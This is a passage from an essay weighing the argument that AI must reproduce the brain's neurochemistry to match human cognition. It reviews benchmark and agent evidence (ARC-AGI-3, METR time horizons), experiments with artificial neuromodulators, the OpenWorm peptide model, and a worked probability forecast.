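ARC-AGI-3 is closer to what Thagard had in mind. It consists of small turn-based games without instructions, so a player has to explore, work out the goal and rules, and then plan. People can solve all of them. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports Astra's scores in two set-ups. In the Standard harness, which treats every company's model alike, the model carries forward only the notes it writes for itself, and Astra scored 62.7%. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's internal reasoning between requests and condenses long sessions, and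 with it Astra scored 99.9%.

A widely shared comparison set this 99.9% against 7.8% for OpenAI's previous model. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the 7.8% came from the Standard harness, so the gap exaggerates how much the model itself improved. The difference between the two harnesses is the most useful part of the result for understanding what AI lacks. With the adapter, Astra scored 96.7% even with its reasoning effort set to "none", 34 points more than with maximum effort and only its own notes. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a similar gain for the previous model, whose scores tripled when its reasoning was preserved and long sessions were condensed. In this case, most of what had looked like a failure to handle unfamiliar situations was a memory problem that ordinary software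 could fix.

Astra also learned the games quickly. ARC Prize had tested about 500 members of the public and recorded how many actions the median successful player took on each level. With the adapter, Astra took fewer actions than that player on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. The people had not been picked for their skill at puzzles, and companies can train their models on the public games, so this doesn't prove that Astra learns more efficiently than people in general. ARC Prize says the games are closed-ended, with rules that never vary, and that it is not claiming Astra is AGI.

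AI does much worse when it needs a good idea in a field where people have already tried the obvious ones. METR gave six models up to $10,000 each to speed up the training of a small language model that volunteers had been improving for two years. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that people spend about $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed, though that estimate is very uncertain. The two best models, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, achieved gains of about 1% and 1.5%. METR estimates that people became better value than the AI once the budget passed a threshold between $0 and $3,300, depending on the model. The project's maintainer thought that about 70% of the AI's ideas were usable but that many weren't very original. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 are both older than Astra, so newer models may do better.

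### Working towards a goal for hours

People can keep at a task for days partly because it matters to them, and the brain's chemistry helps maintain that motivation. The best-known measure of how long a task AI systems can complete is METR's time horizon. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and uses those times to find the length of task that a model completes half the time. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports METR's figures as 4 minutes for GPT-4 in 2023, 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026.

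METR updated the measure on 20 November 2026 with longer and more open-ended tasks. The update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), also states in its title that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report by The Information that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of tasks they can finish is doubling every 3.6 months.

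A horizon of a week does not mean that a model can replace an employee for a week. The people METR times have no background in the project, so METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* suggests thinking of a two-hour task as one a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours. An experienced colleague might need far less time. The longest measurements are also uncertain. METR's range for Opus 4.6 was 5 to 66 hours, and for the January 2026 version of the test, METR (2026) had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks lasting eight hours or more and estimated the times for the rest.

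The horizon is also much shorter when the model has to succeed 80% of the time. The table combines METR's results with internal OpenAI figures.

| System and tasks | About 50% success | 80% success |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, METR's tasks, late 2025 | 4 hours 49 minutes | 27 minutes |
| Claude Mythos Preview, METR's tasks, early 2026 | at least 16 hours | 3–4 hours |
| OpenAI's agents, its own research tasks, October 2026 | 2–4 hours (46% success) | about 16 minutes |

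The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives the model an 80% horizon of 27 minutes. If the model had the same small chance of failing in every minute of work, that figure would be around 93 minutes, or about a third of its 50% horizon, because 0.5 to the power of 0.32 is 0.8. The model therefore seems to have failed at certain tasks, including some short ones, while finishing others that were much longer. Task length would probably matter more if the model failed mainly because it lost interest or lost its way over time.

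The 16 minutes is Naam's estimate in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He raised OpenAI's own figure to allow for researchers giving agents vague or impossible tasks. For Google's agents, he found a horizon of about nine minutes. Forecasts extrapolated from benchmarks imply horizons 33 times as long at OpenAI and 41 times as long at Google. People who know a project may work up to ten times as fast as the people METR timed, which could explain much of the gap. Even so, real work seems to be three or four times harder for AI than the benchmarks suggest.

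ShellBench ran every task three times under identical conditions. GPT-6 Astra had the highest score, yet it passed all three runs on fewer than half the tasks, according to UA.News. Language models choose their words partly at random, so a model can make an early mistake in one run and not in another. Models might be more consistent if they checked their work better, but there's no obvious reason why a hormone would help.

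### Judgement and human help

Some of the new tasks in METR's November update depend on judgement. In one, models designed tests of AI capability, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) relays these results from MIT Technology Review.

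OpenAI's reports on its own research show a similar weakness. In September, OpenAI said in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had an automated "research intern" that could carry out well-defined tasks under human direction. But people had stepped in at least once in over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully. In a November report with the same main title, OpenAI estimated that the rate at which agents succeed on their own rose between March and October from 23% to 46% for tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. Agents managed 79% of the jobs that involved monitoring a training run, but only 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that serve models to users.

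These figures may overstate the agents' abilities, since TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* notes that work they have apparently finished can contain mistakes that are hard for people to correct. In interviews reported by Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026), the researchers who did the main training of GPT-6 Astra credited people with all of its central ideas. For GPT-6.2 Astra, some researchers described developing ideas in conversation with OpenAI's coding agent, and one said their own idea began to work well only after the agent suggested a change. Researchers also complained that agents lack "research taste".

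Poor judgement is the weakness of current AI that best fits the biological-detail argument. If Thagard is right about emotions, a machine without them should do well when somebody else has defined success and badly when it has to decide for itself what would be useful. METR and OpenAI found roughly this pattern.

But we would expect the same pattern from the way companies train AI. They train models by trial and reward, which works best when a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and coding. Nobody can quickly check whether a research direction was a good choice, so models get much less training in choosing one. Human researchers learn to judge which projects are worth pursuing by seeing, over years, which ones work out, and models get little of that kind of feedback.

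Thagard's patients, who could calculate but made terrible decisions, sound a lot like Astra as Zvi describes it. The patients had lost connections between brain regions, so the resemblance suggests a problem with architecture more than with chemistry.

If models lack judgement because they lack the right practice, and not because they lack the brain's chemistry, they should improve without that chemistry as companies find ways to reward good judgement. The rise from 13% to 35% on OpenAI's longer tasks is some evidence for this, but OpenAI warns that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate, and few of those tasks may require much judgement.

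### Data, energy and learning on the job

Children learn to talk from far less language than a model needs. The organisers of BabyLM, a competition to train models on small amounts of text, estimate that a child hears fewer than 100 million words by the age of 13. Meta trained Llama 3, released in 2024, on more than 15 trillion tokens, or word fragments, which is over 100,000 times as much.

Chemistry might well explain some of this difference. Dopamine and acetylcholine affect when synapses change and by how much, so they may help a brain learn more from the few experiences that matter. But children also have brains that evolved to learn language, and they can see and touch what people are talking about and choose what to explore next. Nobody has separated these causes well enough to say how much each contributes. Astra's speed at ARC-AGI-3 also shows that a model can learn a new task from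 little experience after an enormous amount of training, much as an adult can learn a card game in minutes after decades of learning other things.

The brain's advantage is clearer in energy use. ARC Prize estimates that the energy a person's brain uses would cost 0.067 cents per game as electricity, while Astra's 99.9% run cost $18,817 for the whole set. This isn't a fair comparison, because Astra's price covers hardware and OpenAI's margin, and ARC Prize had to pay its human players about $13 a game before bonuses. Still, a brain is much more energy-efficient than a data centre, probably in part because of its chemistry. As with Thagard's energy argument, this difference affects the cost of AI more than its ability.

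Another weakness, which Karpathy raised, is that most deployed models do not keep learning, although they can write notes or search old conversations. Continuing to train a network causes other problems. In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, Dohare and colleagues (2024) trained networks on a long series of tasks and found that they gradually lost the ability to learn new ones. The brain may use chemistry to stay able to learn, but in these networks a few lines of code prevented the loss by regularly resetting a small number of little-used units.

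### Robots

The gap between AI and people is probably widest in physical work, which the Forecasting Research Institute's definition of AGI leaves out. In the 2025 BEHAVIOR Challenge, simulated robots attempted 50 household chores, and the winning entry scored only 26%, even with credit for partly finished chores. Robots may have improved since then.

The robots' clumsiness seems better explained by a lack of data than by a lack of chemistry. Chemistry matters to human movement, as Parkinson's disease shows, but most hormones and neuropeptides act far too slowly to guide the hand in the fraction of a second it takes to catch a slipping cup. The internet contains a vast amount of text but no comparable record of the forces and movements involved in washing up. If data is the problem, practice should help. In *A VLA That Learns From Experience* (2025), the robotics company Physical Intelligence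 found that one of its models more than doubled its rate of work on some of its hardest tasks after learning from its own attempts and from human corrections.

### Networks with artificial neuromodulators

Researchers can also test the role of chemistry directly, by adding something like a neuromodulator to an artificial network and seeing whether it performs better. Miconi and colleagues (2019) did this in *Backpropamine*. They gave each connection a part that could go on changing after training:

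strength = w + αH, where H increases by M·x·y at each step

Here w is the ordinary weight, which stays fixed after training. H starts at zero and records how often the two connected units, with activities x and y, have been active together. The number α sets how much that record affects the connection. M acts as the neuromodulator. The network produces M at every step, so it controls when its own connections change and in which direction.

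In one task, a network had to work out from rewards which of several patterns was the target. Networks with M learned to do this, but networks whose connections changed without M did not, and neither did networks with fixed connections. The method helped much less with predicting text. A standard network with the same number of adjustable values had a perplexity, a measure of how uncertain a model is about the next word, of about 104. The method lowered it to about 102.5, an improvement of less than 2%.

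In *Learning to Continually Learn*, Beaulieu and colleagues (2020) used one neural network to turn parts of another up or down depending on the input. The system learned 600 kinds of handwritten character one after another and forgot far less than the best earlier method. This is the kind of mode-setting that dopamine and peptides do in the crab's stomach, and it helped most with learning new things without losing old ones.

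In *Structured flexibility in recurrent neural networks via neuromodulation*, Costacurta and colleagues (2024) had a small network output a few numbers that scaled groups of connections in a larger one. The larger network learned several standard laboratory tasks more accurately than a similar network without those signals. They also showed mathematically that this scaling gives a network something like the gates in an LSTM, a design from 1997 that controls what a network remembers and forgets. Engineers had therefore been using a rough counterpart of neuromodulation for decades, mostly without calling it that.

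More recently, Mei and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the adaptive and continuous learning capabilities of artificial neural networks*, argue that modelling a single modulator is too simple, because in the brain several act together and their roles overlap. In a small demonstration, parts inspired by dopamine and noradrenaline improved a network's performance on a task in which it had to respond to one signal and hold back for another. Behrouz, Zhong and Mirrokni (2025), at Google, built a memory called Titans that keeps changing while the model is in use and stores more when its input is unexpected. Noradrenaline may do something similar when it helps people remember startling events, though the researchers did not set out to imitate a neuromodulator. Titans did better than standard language-model designs of similar size at predicting text and at finding details in texts of more than two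 million tokens.

These results support the modest form of premise 2, that a machine benefits from some counterpart to neuromodulation. They count somewhat against premise 3, because every useful addition was only a few numbers or a small extra network. The experiments were small by current standards, and none tested whether an artificial neuromodulator would improve the judgement or reliability of a leading model.

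### Whether benchmarks miss what matters

Sceptics reply that test scores are weak evidence of intelligence. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that METR's best-known graph counts a model as able to do a task if it succeeds half the time, which is too low a rate for reliable work. The graph covers only software tasks, so it doesn't show that a model could watch a new two-hour film and discuss the plot sensibly. He also thinks that much of the recent progress comes from giving models tools such as code interpreters. This matters to his dispute about symbolic reasoning, but it doesn't support the case for chemistry, because these tools don't use brain chemistry either.

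In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin cites METR's own list of ways in which its tasks differ from real work. A computer can score every task, none involves dealing with other agents, and few penalize mistakes or require care with scarce resources. He concludes that the results provide almost no evidence about whether AI will replace large numbers of workers. That conclusion is too strong, because agents have also improved at OpenAI's real research tasks, though from a much lower level. METR also warned, in its study of Anthropic, that an index of easily checked tasks might overstate real progress, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

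The best support for the sceptics comes from tests on real work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee, including the two models that lead its general index of AI capability. So benchmarks miss something important about work. This doesn't show that the missing ability depends on chemistry, and a sceptic who claims it does has to say what that ability is.

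The claim becomes testable once sceptics name a task in advance, say how well people do it under the same conditions, and state what result would change their minds. Where success is a matter of judgement, the markers should not know whether a human or a machine did the work. ARC Prize came close to such a test with ARC-AGI-3. Before the launch, its researchers expected AI to keep needing more actions than people to master a new game, and they built a way to count the actions. Six months later, Astra showed that AI no longer needed more actions than people.

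METR could use its test-design task to check a sceptic's claim that good judgement needs emotion and emotion needs chemistry. Models have so far produced no useful designs. The sceptic could predict that they will do no better even with a good memory and several years' worth of feedback on which designs METR's staff found useful. Someone who blames the lack of practice would expect them to improve.

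## Which findings would settle the question, and how to put the argument into a forecast

The dispute is mostly about premises 2 and 3. Together they amount to the claim, H, that a machine must reproduce the brain's chemistry in molecular detail to match human cognition. Anyone who uses H in a forecast should be able to name a finding that would change their mind. The table gives five tests, and its waiting times are rough guesses.

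| Test | Expected if H is true | Expected if H is false | Who could run it, and how soon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add a chemical layer to a worm or fly model and predict activity and behaviour that nobody used to build it | Predictions keep improving as modellers add molecular detail | A few numbers per signal or cell type give nearly all the improvement | Worm and fly laboratories; one to three years for a simple layer, much longer for full chemistry |
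| Check whether a model without chemistry learns and changes state as the animal does | It fails, even with a few slowly changing variables added | It succeeds, perhaps after adding those variables | Laboratories that study fish, flies and chicks; two to five years |
| Train AI systems with and without a mechanism taken from biology, at equal computing power and several sizes | The mechanism helps more in larger systems, and only close copies of the chemistry work | The mechanism helps little, or a crude version works as well | AI companies, or universities at smaller sizes; months |
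| Track abilities that sceptics named in advance | Scores stall well below human level despite more computing power, data and practice | Scores keep rising, perhaps slowly | Independent evaluators; at least three years |
| See whether AI reaches human level without any such mechanism | It never does | It does at some point | Anyone; no fixed date |

### Adding chemistry to a worm

The most specific plan for the first test is *DD006* (2026), a design document from the volunteer project OpenWorm. The project's model has so far had only synapses and direct electrical connections, and the plan would add the 31,479 possible peptide links that Ripoll-Sánchez and colleagues mapped.

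In the plan, a neuron releases a peptide when the calcium inside it passes a threshold. Less of the peptide reaches neurons that are further away, and the receptors there switch on and off over seconds to minutes. Active receptors change how easily current flows through the cell's channels:

g = g₀(1 + mR)

Here g₀ is the channel's usual conductance (how easily it lets current through), R is the fraction of receptors that are active, and m is the strength of their effect. If m is 0.5 and 40% of the receptors are active, the conductance rises by 20%.

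The volunteers would run the model with the peptides switched on and then off, and compare it with Randi and colleagues' recordings of normal worms and of mutants that have trouble releasing peptides. The model should match normal worms better with peptides on than off, and with peptides off it should match the mutants better than the normal worms. The difference that peptides make in the model should have a correlation above 0.3 with the difference between the two kinds of worm. The model should also reproduce the effects of at least three known peptide deletions to within 30%.

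These pass marks are very useful because they were written down before anyone had a result, but they are lenient, since a correlation of 0.3 accounts for only 9% of the variation. The comparison is also imperfect because the mutants have trouble releasing dopamine and similar chemicals, which the peptide layer leaves out. Extra links also give a model more ways to fit the data, especially as OpenWorm often doesn't know whether a peptide excites or inhibits and plans to try both. A fair test therefore needs a control with as many peptide links, but between randomly chosen neurons. The existing evidence leans slightly against a large improvement, because *Bridging the gap between the connectome and whole-brain activity in C. elegans* found none from adding links beyond the wiring.

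If the model passed, it would show that peptides matter to a worm, which few people doubt. It would also count slightly against H, because the successful layer would be so simple. OpenWorm replaces all the reactions between a receptor and a channel with one multiplication. Including those reactions would add around 200,000 variables, and nobody has measured most of the rates. The OpenWorm roadmap (2026) leaves them to a later stage with no date, to be added only when comparisons with real worms require it. If worms are a good guide to the question, a supporter of H should expect those comparisons to require it.

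The roadmap's target for a working peptide layer was December 2026, but it lists that stage as only proposed and dependent on earlier stages. The simulation would also be slow. OpenWorm expects 15 milliseconds of simulated time to take 15 to 25 minutes with peptides included. At that rate, simulating the 30 seconds or so that a peptide takes to fade in one of its examples would take three to five weeks. Comparing neural activity doesn't require a simulated body, so simulations for that comparison may run faster.

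Modelling the full chemistry would take much longer. OpenWorm compares the task to building a 2012 model of a bacterium with only 525 genes, for which researchers spent about six person-years collecting 1,900 values from 900 papers. Its volunteers think only 200 to 300 signalling genes matter for the worm's neurons, and they hope AI systems trained on proteins can predict many of the missing values. If that works, progress in AI would bring detailed chemical models closer and weaken premise 4.

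### Two ways to model the same worm

In *To reverse engineer an entire nervous system*, Haspel, Boyden and colleagues (2023) propose activating neurons in many worms and fitting a function for each neuron that predicts its output from its inputs. The function would include the effects of peptides without modelling what happens inside the cell. They estimate, with considerable uncertainty, that this requires 900,000 seconds of recording, for example ten seconds from each of 90,000 worms. One automated set-up could handle about 50,000 worms a year, so the recording might take less than two years. However, ten seconds is too short to see the effects of a peptide that acts over several minutes, so testing H would require longer sessions.

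In *Whole-brain, bottom-up neuroscience*, Boyden and Körding (2025) propose mapping the molecules, wiring and activity of the same worms, then modelling how the molecules produce each neuron's behaviour. To check the model, they might delete an ion channel from it and from a real worm, and see whether the two change in the same way.

Building both kinds of model from the same worms would test directly whether molecular detail improves predictions. The molecular model should do better when researchers delete a single molecule, because the other model doesn't represent molecules. That result would be useful for medicine but wouldn't be good evidence for H. The evidence would be much better if the molecular model also did better with *intact* worms in situations new to both models. Researchers could start with existing tools such as *CeDNe*, software that combines data on the worm's wiring,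 peptides and activity, or the modular worm model in *Modular integration of neural connectomics, dynamics and biomechanics* (2025).

Larval zebrafish are probably the best vertebrates for repeating the test. *ZAPBench* (2025) is a standard test of how well a model predicts recorded activity, cell by cell, across a fish's whole brain. A wiring map of the same brain is planned.

Any such comparison needs a standard for success. Feather, Khosla and colleagues (2025), in *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test*, suggest that a model should match an animal's behaviour and internal activity as closely as individual animals match each other. Human-level AI would need to meet only the behavioural standard.

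### Learning and changes of state

A model could pass these tests and still leave out most of what the biological-detail argument is about. Haspel and colleagues exclude learning because it takes longer than their recordings, and *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics* (2026) describes one of the leading worm models as covering a specific kind of behaviour, not the whole nervous system. Zanichelli and colleagues grade models by whether they learn over seconds, days or years, and human work requires learning over all three timescales.

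*A newborn embodied Turing test for view-invariant object recognition* (2023) proposes a test of learning that uses newborn chicks. Researchers raise the chicks in controlled surroundings, so they know what the chicks could have seen. They then give an artificial system with a simulated body the same experience and check whether it learns to recognise objects as the chicks do. Chemistry may well help brains learn from little experience, so a system that passed without it would be good evidence against H. Failure might only mean that the system had the wrong learning rule.

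Worms can also be used to test whether a model captures changes of state. A worm looking for food sometimes roams quickly in long, straight runs and sometimes dwells in one place, moving slowly and turning often. Peptides and serotonin control the switch between the two, which happens over minutes. OpenWorm hopes that switching will emerge once its model has peptides, though the model can pass without it. If switching does emerge, someone should try replacing all the peptides in the model with one or two slowly changing numbers.

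The same approach would suit the study of how zebrafish give up. Modellers could build one version with neurons alone, a second that adds a running total of failures, and a third that adds astrocyte chemistry. Suppose the first model never gave up, but the second gave up when real fish do, even at new levels of difficulty. The chemistry would then be how a fish keeps count, and a machine could count in some other way.

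### Tests on AI itself

Experiments on AI systems give more direct evidence about human-level work than experiments on worms do. Earlier studies added artificial neuromodulators to small networks, often with good results, but a forecaster needs to know how the benefit changes as networks grow. One measure is how much more computing power a network without neuromodulators needs to match one that has them.

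Suppose a plain network needs twice as much computing power as one with the biological mechanism, at every size. The largest AI supercomputers have doubled in speed about every nine months, so the mechanism's advantage would equal roughly nine months of hardware progress. If the factor were 2 for small networks, 10 for medium ones and 100 for large ones, plain networks might never catch up in practice. To measure the factor fairly, researchers would have to tune both kinds of network equally carefully, because people tend to put more effort into their own invention than into the alternative. They should also test a non-biological addition of the same size.

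A large benefit from an artificial neuromodulator would support the weaker claim that AI lacks something useful that brains have. But it might shorten forecast timelines, because the neuromodulator is software and companies could adopt it within months. The result would support H only if crude versions failed and the mechanism worked better the more closely it copied real chemistry.

Watching for a plateau takes longer and requires more care. Besides naming the abilities, sceptics would have to say how long a stall must last. Three years seems a reasonable minimum, since a shorter stall might only mean that the next method isn't ready. Companies would also have to keep trying, because a stall caused by a lack of money would not be evidence about brains. Even a real plateau would show only that something was missing. To connect it with chemistry, sceptics would have to predict correctly which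 abilities would stall, such as holding to an aim for months, and which would not.

Anthony Zador and many other researchers named some abilities in advance in *Toward Next-Generation Artificial Intelligence* (2022). They proposed an "embodied Turing test", which an artificial animal passes if observers can't tell its behaviour from a real one's. An artificial beaver might have to build a dam, or an artificial squirrel jump through trees. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) gives a reason to take such tests seriously: human intelligence probably grew out of older circuits for controlling the body. That may be true, but engineers don't have to develop abilities in the order evolution did. Language models came before good robots, and an AI could fulfil most of the forecasts described earlier without being able to pass an embodied Turing test.

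If AI reaches human level without detailed chemistry, H is false. Failure to reach it by any given date can't prove H true, because a supporter of short timelines can always ask for another year. Those supporters should therefore say in advance how long a delay would make them take H more seriously.

### A worked forecast

All the probabilities in this example are invented. Suppose that a forecaster gives H a 10% chance of being true. If it is true, the forecaster thinks human-level AI has a 5% chance of arriving by 2040. If it is false, the chance is 60%. The forecast is the average of the two, weighted by how likely each case is:

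P(AI by 2040) = 0.10 × 0.05 + 0.90 × 0.60 = 0.545

Someone who gives H a 50% chance but agrees with the other numbers gets:

P(AI by 2040) = 0.50 × 0.05 + 0.50 × 0.60 = 0.325

With these numbers, each additional ten percentage points of belief in H lowers the forecast by 5.5 points. The 5% matters much less when H is unlikely, so raising it to 20% would change the first forecast by only 1.5 points.

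The effect on the median date is less even. Suppose that, if H is false, the chance of human-level AI reaches 50% in 2036 and then rises by 2.5 points a year. Giving H a 10% probability moves the median by about two years, to 2038. If H has a 50% probability, the overall chance reaches 50% only when the chances in the two cases add up to 100%, for example 90% if H is false and 10% if it is true, which could be decades later.

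Suppose a test gives a result that was four times as likely if H is false as if it is true. The odds on H were 1 to 9, and the result makes them 1 to 36, so the probability falls from 0.10 to 1/37, or about 0.027. The forecast rises by about 4 points, from 0.545 to about 0.585. For the person who started at 50%, even odds become 1 to 4, the probability falls to 0.20, and the forecast rises by 16.5 points, from 0.325 to 0.49.

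The factor of four is the hardest number to choose, and it's best to choose it before the result comes in. For example, a forecaster might think a peptide layer is 90% likely to improve a worm model if H is true and 70% likely if H is false, since peptides can matter to worms in either case. An improvement would then raise a 10% belief in H to only 12.5% and lower the forecast by about 1.4 points. News reports would probably overstate the result's importance.

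H also leaves out the weaker possibility that AI needs only a simple counterpart to some of the brain's chemistry. The 60% chance of human-level AI by 2040 if H is false already includes that possibility. For example, a forecaster might give the weaker possibility a 30% probability, with a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2040 if it is true. They would then give a 60% probability to the case where nothing from brain chemistry is missing, with a 65% chance by 2040. The total is still 0.005 + 0.15 + 0.39 = 0.545. The weaker possibility doesn't justify a further reduction unless the forecaster overlooked it when estimating the chance by 2040 if H is false.

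### Common errors

Ignorance about the brain is a reason to be less certain about H in both directions. People often conclude that AI must need some part of the brain's chemistry because nobody fully understands what it does. This reasoning is flawed, since it would be just as strong whatever the chemistry turned out to do. Nobody fully understands how large language models produce their answers either, and companies built them anyway.

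It's also a mistake to conclude that intelligence needs something because brains use it. The evidence offered usually comes entirely from drugs, injuries or mutants, with no mention of machines. Removing a part shows only what one design depends on. Draining the oil from a petrol car will soon ruin its engine, but that doesn't show that cars need engine oil, because electric cars don't.

Counting the same doubt twice is harder to notice. Someone might start from a survey of experts and lower its forecast to account for biology, although some of the experts had already done so. In the worked example, the 0.545 already includes a 10% chance of H. Someone who mistook it for the forecast that applies if H is false, and then allowed for H again, would get about 0.50. The same mistake happens when someone lists "AI learns too slowly" and "AI has no neuromodulators" as separate reasons for delay,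 but thinks neuromodulators matter because they make learning fast. A useful check is whether solving the first problem would make the second irrelevant.

The last error is to name the required detail only after a machine has succeeded without it. *Bio-inspired AI* (2024) criticizes people for reinterpreting the goal of the Turing test whenever a new tool reaches it. In this debate, the list of things that AI supposedly lacks changes after each success, while the forecast date for human-level AI stays the same. Revising a test can be reasonable, since some tests turn out to be easier than they looked. But anyone who said that a task required the brain's chemistry, and then saw a machine do it without that chemistry, should lower their probability for H before suggesting another task.
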